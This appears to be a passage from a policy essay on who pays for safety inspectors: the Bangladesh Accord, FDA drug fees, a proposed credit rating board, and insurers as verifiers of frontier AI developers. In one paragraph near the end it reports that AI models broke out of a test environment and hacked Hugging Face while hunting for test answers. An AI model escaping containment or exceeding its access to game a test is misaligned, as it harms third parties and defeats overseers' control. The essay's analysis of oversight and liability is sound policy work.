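In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The following month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract under which the brands paid for inspections of the factories that supplied them. Each brand paid a fee of up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much it bought from the country.

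Brands and unions held equal numbers of seats on the Accord's steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided an independent chair. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. Unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence, the committee could not interfere with the inspector's choice of when to inspect or what to publish. This resembles the safeguard suggested earlier for a pool, whose board can remove an auditor only for faults defined in advance.

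By the end of September 2014, the Accord had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems, an average of over 70 per factory. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord completes inspections in 1,106 factories* (2014) quotes the chief inspector, Brad Loewen, as saying that every factory had hazards. According to Just Style, workers in 97 per cent of the factories lacked a safe way out, often because gates could be locked or goods were stored in front of the exits. Inspectors who wanted to please the factories would be unlikely to report so many hazards.

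The Accord published its findings and a repair plan for each factory. ISHN's *Progress report* (2014) describes those for the first 50 factories. A worker or union official could compare the plan with the building and check whether a repair, such as removing a gate, had been made.

Repairs took much longer than inspections. Many factories missed their deadlines, although the Accord counted a factory as behind schedule if even one item was late. A later progress report, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, put the share of problems fixed at 81 per cent. That figure included repairs that factories had reported as well as those that inspectors had verified, and only 107 factories had finished everything on their original lists.

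The Accord could press for repairs because the brands had promised to act on its findings. A brand had to help its suppliers find money for the repairs and stop buying from any factory that refused to cooperate. The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke these promises. They did so twice, and both brands settled, one for more than $2 million.

Pressure from Bangladesh's government and factory owners forced the Accord to hand its staff and inspections to a new national body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), in June 2020. Factory owners now sit on the RSC's board with brands and unions, so the inspected firms have a vote they did not have before. The Daily Star reports that the RSC has no legal power to make brands stop buying from factories that fail to make progress, and that in one period it completed only ten of 100 planned boiler inspections. However, brands that signed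 the successor agreements are still bound by them, so these factories may still lose some buyers.

By June 2026, inspectors from the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC) had verified the repair of 81 per cent of 156,325 problems, according to its *RSC BSA Progress Rate Report* (2026). The figure rises to 88 per cent if it includes repairs that factories have reported but the RSC has not yet confirmed. The 81 per cent isn't comparable with the figure from the Accord's time, which included unverified repairs, because the method of calculation changed in January 2026. These totals show that the RSC is still inspecting, but not whether it has become more lenient. Someone would have to reinspect a sample of its factories to find out.

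### A drug levy that the payers renegotiate

Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell new medicines. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million. A company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides and can't take its drug to a rival agency, so no single company has much financial influence over the reviewers.

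The drug industry as a whole has more influence over the FDA than any single company does. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the industry over how much the fees will raise and what the agency will promise in return, mainly deadlines for its reviews. Congress then votes on the result. The fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, so many reviewers would lose their jobs if the renewal failed.

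For the first ten years, the terms of the levy allowed the FDA to spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. Congress relaxed that restriction in 2002, and again in 2007 after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

The fees sped up reviews. Congress's auditors found in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 3.47 per cent of the new drugs approved between 1993 and 2000, compared with 3.10 per cent of those approved in the eight years before. That difference amounts to about one drug in a group of 250, which is too small to mean much.

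Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions about the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years. Their estimate supports the fees as a policy, but it is weaker evidence on whether the FDA became more lenient, since a better-funded agency could review drugs faster without lowering its standards.

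The deadlines are a more worrying part of the bargain. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. Reviewers may have rushed to meet a target that the industry had helped to set, or difficult drugs may have taken longer to review. FDA staff disputed the data, and the two sides disagreed about whether the pattern held after the data were corrected.

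The evidence suggests that companies funding an inspector may influence how quickly it works and what it doesn't examine, even when they can't buy a verdict. It does not show that the fees made the FDA subservient to the industry.

### The board that never assigned a rating

After the 2008 financial crisis, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed to stop banks from choosing who rated their mortgage securities and similar products. The Senate approved their amendment 64 to 35, according to HousingWire's *Dodd Bill Amendment Will Assign Credit Rating Agencies Deals*. The amendment had the same purpose as the platform Mathis and colleagues had suggested.

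The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reproduces the text of a proposal for assigning credit ratings. A bank that wanted a first rating would have had to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board. The board would have picked a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other published method, and could not have asked which agency the bank preferred. An agency could have refused an assignment only by explaining why in writing, and the explanation would later have become public. The bank would still have paid the agency a "reasonable fee", and the agencies would have funded the board.

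Investor representatives would have held a majority of the board's seats. The banks, the rating agencies and independent members would each have had at least one. Members could not have accepted loans or valuable gifts from the firms involved. A member who discussed a job with one of those firms would have had to disclose the discussion and step aside from anything that concerned the firm.

The board would also have evaluated each agency every year and could have given the better ones more work. This would have rewarded accuracy, but it takes a long time to tell whether ratings are accurate. The board's criteria also included how an agency's ratings compared with those of its rivals. If the board had relied heavily on that comparison, the only agency to see a danger could have lost work for reporting it.

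The biggest gap was that a bank could still buy more ratings after getting the assigned one. If the board's agency gave a security a mediocre rating, the bank could have hired two friendlier agencies and advertised their ratings, as long as it didn't present them as the assigned one. Investors who knew about the scheme would have given the assigned rating more weight, but those whose rules required only at least one high rating might not have cared.

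The amendment never took full effect. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, attributes its removal from the final bill to an outcry from the rating industry. The final law, in US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2018), directed the SEC to study the idea first, then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. That wording gave the SEC broad discretion not to act.

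The SEC published its study in December 2012. Orrick reports that the study set out the advantages and drawbacks of assignment and of two broad alternatives, and proposed a round-table discussion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), the study found that random assignment could reduce the conflict of interest but might fail because banks could keep shopping for supplementary ratings. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but did not follow it with a rule.

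Opponents had some good arguments. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, warned that agencies would lobby the board for business, that board members might have personal interests in the firms, and that politicians would put pressure on the board. The PCAOB's recent history makes the concern about political pressure hard to dismiss. At the round table, an S&P representative said that assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. This was a reasonable worry in 2013, when the market was still weak, although S&P also had a large business to protect.

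The two sides also disagreed about competition. Three agencies had produced about 94 per cent of existing ratings of these products. According to Hamilton (2013), Republican leaders of the House oversight committee argued that the SEC would entrench those three if it put assignment ahead of its other work on ratings. Franken (2013), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, argued that assigning work on merit would give smaller agencies their first real chance. Either could have been right, depending on how the board judged merit. A board that insisted on long experience would have favoured the three agencies whose ratings had just failed. Dyess suggests a fund to help smaller agencies gain experience, and concludes that the board would have had conflicts of its own but would still have been better than no change.

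One of the alternatives, an existing SEC programme, had already done poorly. It required banks to share their data so that agencies they had not hired could publish competing ratings, which might have kept the hired agencies honest. Franken told the Senate that the programme had produced only one or two ratings. Agencies had little reason to do the work unpaid, especially if a harsh rating might put off future customers. Rival AI auditors may be reluctant to volunteer to check each other's work for the same reasons.

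### What separates the stricter funds from the weaker ones

| Body | Who pays | Who controls the board and budget | Who assigns inspectors | What outsiders can read | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear utilities, through voluntary dues | Utility executives | INPO | Almost nothing | Pressure from other utilities, dearer insurance, action by the NRC |
| PCAOB | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory levy | The SEC | The PCAOB, which checks auditors that companies have chosen | A report on each firm | Fines and bans for auditors |
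| Bangladesh Accord, 2013–2020 | Clothing brands, under a binding contract | Brands and unions equally, with an independent chair | The chief safety inspector | A report on each factory | Loss of orders |
| FDA drug fees | Drug makers, through compulsory fees | The government, on terms negotiated with the industry | The FDA | Reviews of approved drugs | No permission to sell |
| Franken's board (never created) | Banks pay the agency; agencies fund the board | A majority from investors, under the SEC | The board, by lottery, rotation or another method | The assigned rating | A worse rating for the bank |

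Making a levy compulsory matters less than one might expect. INPO's dues are voluntary, but for decades no nuclear utility could sensibly stay out. The PCAOB's levy is compulsory, and its budget has still fallen. A voluntary fund is most vulnerable when new firms enter that don't yet need anything from the existing members, as the nuclear startups show. With a compulsory levy, the main risk comes when its terms can be rewritten, which the SEC can do each year and Congress and the drug industry can do every five.

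Inspection seems to work better when the firms being inspected are not the ones paying for it. Brands paid for the Accord, which inspected factories, and companies pay for the PCAOB, which inspects their auditors. These two bodies also have the most public evidence of finding faults, though that may be partly because they publish more. The separation is never complete, since brands wanted cheap clothes from the same factories and companies want untroubled relations with their auditors. A fund for auditing AI developers would lack even this partial separation if the developers alone paid into it.

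Who controls the board has mattered mainly because of the members' motives. The Accord gave half its votes to unions, whose members could die in a fire, and Franken's board would have given most of its votes to investors, who lose money on bad ratings. INPO is strict even though the firms it inspects run it, because those firms are liable for each other's accidents and each can lose from another's carelessness. Without that liability, competitors on a board would have much less reason to be strict with one another and might agree to go easy on everyone.

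Publishing inspection results lets outsiders notice when they change. A law blog could question the PCAOB's latest results because the PCAOB had published comparable figures for years. INPO does not publish its grades, so the public would not know if it had suddenly started giving better ones in 2026. Secrecy may well make plant staff more candid, but an inspection body could keep its interviews private and still publish its grades.

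An inspection body can also lose the power to act on a bad finding while its inspections continue. The RSC kept the Accord's inspectors, buildings and list of factories, and it still publishes its progress, but it lost the authority to make a brand stop buying from a factory that would not make its repairs.

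## Insurers as owners, funders and employers of inspectors

An insurer can act on its inspectors' findings by raising a careless firm's premium or refusing to cover it. It also has a reason to look closely because it pays part of the losses when something goes wrong. Insurers have therefore backed inspections since the eighteenth century, including those of ships, boilers, electrical goods and cars. They still pay the inspectors in some of these trades, while in others the inspected firms took over the cost.

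### Boilers and ships

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,000 people died. The following year, Connecticut chartered the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together and used its own engineers as inspectors. Boiler owners still buy a policy, and the insurer still pays the inspector out of the premium. Explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but steel, safety valves and engineering codes improved at the same time, so we can't tell from the decline how much the inspectors contributed.

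In Germany, boiler owners set up their own inspection bodies. After an explosion at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local owners founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers, and others copied it. Each owner paid dues to a body it shared with many others, so no single owner could dismiss the inspector. The associations later began inspecting lifts, cars and many other things, adopted the name TÜV, and eventually became companies that compete for clients. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's implants and TÜV SÜD certified Vale's dam, each for a client that had hired it. This work was very different from inspecting boilers, so the change in who paid the inspector is only one possible cause of those failures.

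Marine insurers needed to know whether a ship was sound before they covered it. In 1760 customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London, where underwriters met, formed a society to publish a register that graded ships, and subscribers paid for it. Shipowners who disliked the grades started a rival register in 1799, and both lost money. The two merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, under a committee of shipowners, merchants and underwriters, and shipowners began to pay for surveys.

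Owners can now choose among several such classification societies, and an owner facing an expensive repair may look for a society that won't insist on it. The leading societies therefore agreed that a ship must deal with its overdue repairs before changing society. Even so, RINA, which later certified the Ali Enterprises factory, was the classification society for the tanker Erika when it broke up off Brittany in December 1999. French courts convicted RINA over the oil spill, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. Some marine insurers had already begun sending their own surveyors in the 1990s, which suggests that they no longer trusted the owner-paid certificate by itself.

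### Electrical goods and cars

Fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, founded in 1894, because they would have to pay if faulty wiring burned down a building. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and within about 25 years manufacturers' fees covered its costs. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that manufacturers still pay for serious tests because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. But an AI model that escaped its developer's control could attack a company that had never used it, so customers would have less reason to insist on a strict test. Weil's explanation is plausible, but local electrical codes and insurers also demanded the UL mark, so it is unclear how much of the pressure on manufacturers came from buyers.

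American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. The institute crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 models tested earned one of the top two ratings, and carmakers then redesigned many of their cars. If the institute had depended on carmakers' fees, it would have had less reason to introduce a test that most of their cars would do badly on.

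Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the institute contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The institute can deserve only part of the credit, because it existed for only the last four decades of the century, and seat-belt laws, better roads and better medicine also saved lives.

| Body | Who founded it | Who pays for inspection | Evidence on rigour |
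|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford Steam Boiler (1866) | Investors, as an insurer | The insurer, throughout | Fewer explosions, with many possible causes |
| Mannheim association (1866), a forerunner of TÜV | Boiler owners | Members at first; now individual clients | Serious failures in other trades after the change |
| Lloyd's Register (1760) | Underwriters and others at Lloyd's | Subscribers at first; shipowners from 1834 | Some insurers later sent their own surveyors to ships |
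| Underwriters Laboratories (1894) | Fire insurers | Insurers at first; manufacturers within about 25 years | A widely trusted mark, with no measure of missed faults |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (1959) | Car insurers | Insurers, throughout | Introduced a test that most of the first cars did badly on |

### The case for making insurers the verifiers

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would give insurers the job that the FRONTIER Act would give to IVOs. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, and each insurer would decide what evidence to require before offering cover. Developers would still choose their insurers, but an insurer that underpriced the risk to win business would lose money on claims.

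A developer-paid auditor loses by being lenient only if someone shows that its pass was unjustified, whereas an insurer has to pay a valid claim even if everyone agrees that its inspection was reasonable. Claims should therefore also correct unconscious bias, provided they arrive often enough for an over-optimistic insurer to notice its mistake.

Weil proposes that insurers base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how risky a model was, so secrecy would raise the developer's premium. A policy would cover the whole company for a year, but a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

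Sceptics reply that nobody can price a risk that has no history of losses. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any record of losses existed, and reactors before any had melted down. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that in the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure roughly right. But if they meant accidents like Three Mile Island, their rate implies about 11 more in the roughly 4,500 American reactor-years since then, and there have been none. The estimated rate may have been accurate for the reactors of the 1970s and far too high for later ones.

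Weil also says the government could oversee insurers without understanding AI, because it would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and behaved properly. This seems too optimistic. Officials couldn't choose between a $1 billion minimum and a $20 billion one without some idea of the damage a frontier model could do. They would also need to know how many of an insurer's customers a single faulty model could harm at once to check that the insurer was solvent.

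### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance can also make firms less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining and received no AIUC funding for it.

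Trout's model has two steps. The first looks for reasons why firms already take too little care, since insurers can only improve on incentives that are faulty to begin with. Trout finds several in frontier AI:

- A developer may be "judgment-proof", meaning that it could not pay for all the damage it might cause.
- Developers are racing for a very large market, and any of them that slows down to test a model may lose customers.
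- A developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but its rivals share the benefit.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry.
- Founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident about rare dangers.

The second step is to ask whether insurers would do anything about this. Trout expects them to try harder when they cover a few large clients, face losses big enough to threaten their own survival, and specialise in the industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of insurance companies, meets all three conditions. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses their findings to set each plant's premium. It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so rivals can't benefit from its safety work by offering safer plants a lower price.

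Evidence from pollution insurance supports part of the model. Trout cites Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), who found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 per cent when a state scheme stopped paying for clean-ups and tank owners had to buy private insurance instead. Private insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced or closed them. But insurers could easily check a tank's age and construction, and there were enough leaks to learn from. They have neither advantage when assessing whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

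Based on this model, Trout proposes something narrower than a general requirement to buy AI insurance. A few frontier developers would each have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophic risks. Their insurers would need strong financial ratings and could not exclude those risks. If a law instead required many companies to carry about $100 million of general cover, Trout expects that insurers would put little effort into each company, exclude the worst dangers and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

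Trout would also forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout prefers that developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Governments could encourage them to form one by threatening to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer instead, which would probably charge developers more.

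### Doubts, and the record of cyber insurance

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz question the general idea in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout reports, they argue that an insurer has little reason to pay for safety improvements if a competitor can then win over the safer client with a lower premium. They also argue that a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder must pay, isn't a way for insurance to encourage care, because the firm is uninsured for that part. But they accept that specialised insurers can be effective, so their argument doesn't rule out an insurer like American Nuclear Insurers.

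Cyber insurance is the closest large test. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the hope at the time that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could change its rules.

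The market grew, but most of those benefits did not follow. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires. A company might report that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but the insurer could not tell from that answer whether some old accounts were unprotected. Most insurers then set premiums by the company's revenue and industry, so better security saved a company little or nothing. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

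In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write that cyber insurers felt pressure to keep their assessments light, because a company that disliked intrusive questions could buy cover elsewhere. Companies can shop for a lenient auditor in the same way. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers' assessments to be light too, since AI systems are at least as hard to assess and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They favor requiring companies to report incidents and test their systems, rather than waiting for insurers to demand it.

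Others think this is too bleak. The online publication Tech Policy Press credits worried insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout says that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their clients' systems continuously. Trout also argues that even a premium based only on a company's size makes it more expensive to expand a risky business. Such a premium could slow the AI race a little, but it would not reward a careful developer over a careless one of the same size.

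The comparison with cyber insurance also has limits, because a cyber insurer with thousands of small clients can't send engineers to each for a month, whereas an insurer with six frontier developers could. Competition would still be a problem, because a developer could choose an insurer that sent engineers for only a week.

### What a cap on cover does to an insurer's incentives

Even a well-informed insurer has little reason to prevent losses it won't have to pay for. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. On average, this costs society $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy covers only $1 billion pays $1 million of that.

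Now suppose a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve the chance. It would save society $50 million a year, ten times its cost, but would save the insurer only $0.5 million. If the insurer required the developer to pay for the precaution, a rival could win the developer's business by dropping the requirement. Even if the rival charged $0.5 million more, the developer would save $4.5 million a year.

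| Amount of cover | Insurer's average yearly loss | Insurer's yearly saving from the $5m precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $300m | $0.3m | $0.15m |
| $1bn | $1m | $0.5m |
| $2bn | $2m | $1m |
| $10bn | $10m | $5m |
| $20bn | $20m | $10m |
| $100bn | $100m | $50m |

In this example, an insurer would gain from demanding the precaution only if its cover exceeded $10 billion. Trout's minimum of $2 billion is well below that, but the $20 billion that Trout gives as the most commercial insurers could cover would be enough. An insurer that a large claim would ruin may care about more than the average loss, and Trout expects such insurers to work especially hard. But an insurer with $1 billion of cover would have to treat the claim as ten times its actual size before the precaution looked worthwhile.

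The developer would still be liable for the other $99 billion. If it could pay and took the danger seriously, it would adopt the precaution without being told, because halving the chance would save it an average of $49.5 million a year. The cap therefore does the most harm when a developer could not pay or underestimates the risk, which are two of the reasons for involving an insurer.

Weil accepts this limit, writing that insurers would have no more at stake in the most extreme risks than a paid auditor. Weil's main reply is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes. If the $5 million precaution also halved a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million claim, it would save the insurer another $5 million. The total saving of $5.5 million would make the precaution worth demanding.

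In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Better containment could prevent both ordinary insurance claims for such breaches and much worse harm. These two goals overlap less for a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, because it may prevent very few ordinary claims.

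### Making developers liable for each other

Weil next proposes making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe too large for its insurance. In the example, six developers would each owe $16.5 billion of the $99 billion that the policy did not cover. Halving the chance of such a catastrophe would save each developer about $8.3 million a year in expected costs, so the developer at risk would want the $5 million precaution and its five rivals would have good reason to insist on it.

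The model for this is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the time, private insurers would not offer enough cover for a nuclear power industry to start, so the Act added a government guarantee and capped the industry's liability. In 1975 Congress added the shared layer, to which all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than private insurance covers. Today, each owner buys about $500 million of private insurance, and the shared layer brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

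Shared liability alone does not seem to have been enough to make reactor owners set up INPO. They had been liable for each other's accidents for about four years when Three Mile Island melted down, and they founded INPO only afterwards. Trout notes that the shared payments fall due only after an accident, when it is too late for them to encourage care. A mutual would collect premiums from the start. Deciding who belongs in an AI scheme would also be harder, because a company outside it could copy an insured model or release one of its own. Some developers might not have $16.5 billion to pay.

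*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to another difference. The roughly 100 American reactors are at known sites under one regulator, and an accident happens at one of them. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies in many countries, so a law would have to define which losses count as one event. CSIS still recommends a layered scheme of this kind. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, sponsored the paper.

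### A government backstop, near misses and disclosure

A government can promise to pay the losses that private insurers can't. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped offering affordable terrorism cover, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 committed the government to share the largest losses, up to $100 billion a year in total. Such a backstop helps victims and keeps insurance available. But if developers get it for free, it doesn't make the $5 million precaution worthwhile to the insurer, which still saves only $0.5 million. CSIS cites a warning in an industry report that the terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard.

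The government could instead charge each developer a fee that reflected its risk. In the example, a fee for the uncovered $99 billion would be $99 million a year, falling to $49.5 million if the developer took the precaution. The precaution would then clearly be worth buying. Setting the fee is difficult. Nuclear operators' early fees for their government guarantee depended only on how much power a plant could produce, so better safety practices did not reduce them.

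*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes setting the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, about the chance of particular disasters. The survey would pay people for answers that prove more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty even when nobody can check the true answer. The developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers. Nobody has used the method on anything like this scale, and experts who share the same mistaken view would all be paid for repeating it.

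If a developer narrowly avoided a catastrophe, Weil would also let courts add punitive damages that reflected what might have happened. Suppose such a near miss had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, ten times the chance of the catastrophe itself. An award of $9.9 billion for each near miss would then cost the developer an average of $99 million a year, the same as the average annual uncovered loss.

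Punitive damages for near misses would penalize developers for dangerous conduct before anyone dies, but a court would have to estimate how close the developer came to causing a disaster and how bad it would have been. Trout doubts that courts could do this consistently and warns that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process. A developer might also spend more on lawyers than on safety, or try to conceal near misses. Some American states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages. In those states, the developer alone would pay, so the damages would not make its insurer any stricter.

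A duty to disclose looks more practical. Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Back-checks could then expose an insurer that had misreported its tests, but, as with IVOs, they could not settle a disagreement about tail risk.

### What an insurer can gain by looking away

An insurer that inspects a developer also wants to keep it as a customer. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year. At 6 per cent, a $300 million policy would bring in $18 million a year. If the insurer's engineers found a weakness that added two percentage points to the yearly chance of a full payout, it would cost the insurer an average of $6 million a year. An insurer that had expected to earn more than that from the policy would do better to overlook the weakness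 than to lose the client.

The insurer could instead charge $6 million more. But a rival whose engineers had missed the weakness could offer the old price and win the business. In a market with few claims, developers could therefore end up with the insurers that most underestimate their risk, even if every insurer tries to be accurate. Weil expects competition to push prices towards the right level. That is reasonable for losses that happen every year, but an insurer that underprices losses that happen once in decades can look well run and profitable for a long time.

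A verifier that is also an insurer has a reason to withhold evidence of failures. After a cyberattack, insurers often provide a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that some of these lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was hacked, in case a claimant later used the findings in court. Schwarcz and Wolff report that, as a result, insurers don't always know which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded. An auditor paid by a verification pool wouldn't have to pay the claim, so it would have less reason to hide a failure.

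Trout sees transparency laws and clearer liability as the only real remedy. If developers had to pay for certain harms regardless of fault, neither they nor their insurers would gain as much by hiding evidence of carelessness. When liability depends on fault, courts often judge a firm's care against industry practice. An insurer that covered every developer might then resist better safeguards, because once some clients adopted them, the others would be easier to sue.

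Inspectors' independence also depends on who owns the insurer. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive's inspectors would be little more independent of the developer than an internal safety team. A mutual, which is owned by the developers it insures, would be more independent of any one of them. But if most members wanted to release models faster, they could elect a board that agreed, unless most of the seats went to people an accident would harm.

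### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

AIUC already combines several of these roles. When it launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company aimed to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, systems that can act without constant human supervision. AIUC wrote its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and customers must be certified against it to get cover. Third parties test the systems every quarter. According to CSIS, AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and the voice AI company ElevenLabs became a policyholder in February 2026.

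An advantage of combining certification and insurance is that the certifier loses money if its standard leaves out an important danger, and it can learn from claims what to add. But a stricter standard means fewer certified customers to sell insurance to, and AIUC gets the business immediately, while claims come later, if at all. This is a milder version of the problem Arthur Andersen had when it sold Enron both audits and consulting.

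The size of the advantage depends on how much of each claim the company itself pays. Armilla AI, another seller of AI insurance, arranges cover on behalf of Lloyd's insurers that put up the money. A firm in that position can lose its backers if it chooses clients badly, but the backers bear most of the immediate loss. The insurance will make a certifier careful only if the certifier pays a substantial share of the claims on every policy.

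AIUC's founders also have close ties to the companies and evaluators they might deal with. Rune Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic. Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer, and was on its board when he and Kvist made their case for AI insurance with Trout. AIUC is also one of AVERI's donors. These ties don't show that anyone's judgement is biased, but the quarterly tests would be more convincing with published back-checks by an organisation that AIUC did not select.

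Frontier audits are supposed to prevent catastrophes, but AIUC mostly insures against the ordinary failures of AI products. In Trout's model, insurers have the least room to reduce harm from such failures, because customers who might suffer from a bad product already have a reason to demand a better one. Even a good record at AIUC would therefore be weak evidence that an insurer could verify a frontier developer's safeguards against catastrophe.

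### Insurers are leaving as well as arriving

A few companies started to offer AI insurance, while many others prepared to stop covering AI risks. Most business policies were written before AI was widely used and neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they can't inspect for a risk they haven't noticed. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an industry estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies.

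More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude some AI losses from their policies, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of these requests by April, according to CSIS. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover merely because a claimant mentioned AI. Not every insurer that gets permission will use it, and AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion.

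The attack on Hugging Face shows how unclear the remaining cover can be. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most cyber policies cover attacks by an unauthorised person or with malicious code that a person deployed. A model acting without human direction doesn't clearly fit either description.

Insurers' main worry is that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance normally works because a fire at one client's warehouse doesn't spread to all the others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business use. The report, whose authors include staff of AIUC, several insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, still forecasts that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers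 share data and agree on standards. For the worst catastrophes, it suggests arrangements such as a mutual for frontier developers, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds obstacles to both catastrophe bonds and government backstops. A catastrophe bond needs a measurable trigger, like the strength of an earthquake, and nobody has agreed on one for AI. A government backstop could cover the largest losses, but it has little political support because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to consider one.

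Others expect the gap to close without government help. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another scholar of liability law, argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies, they said, and a separate market would develop as it had for cyber risks. The following month CFC, a specialist insurer, added AI cover to seven of its products. These products are still small, and cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

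Frontier developers need far more cover than insurers now sell them. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that few if any would willingly offer much more than $500 million of cover for catastrophic AI risks. A law that required $2 billion of cover would therefore also have to create an insurer to provide it.

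## Proposals for an AI verification pool, tested against the evidence

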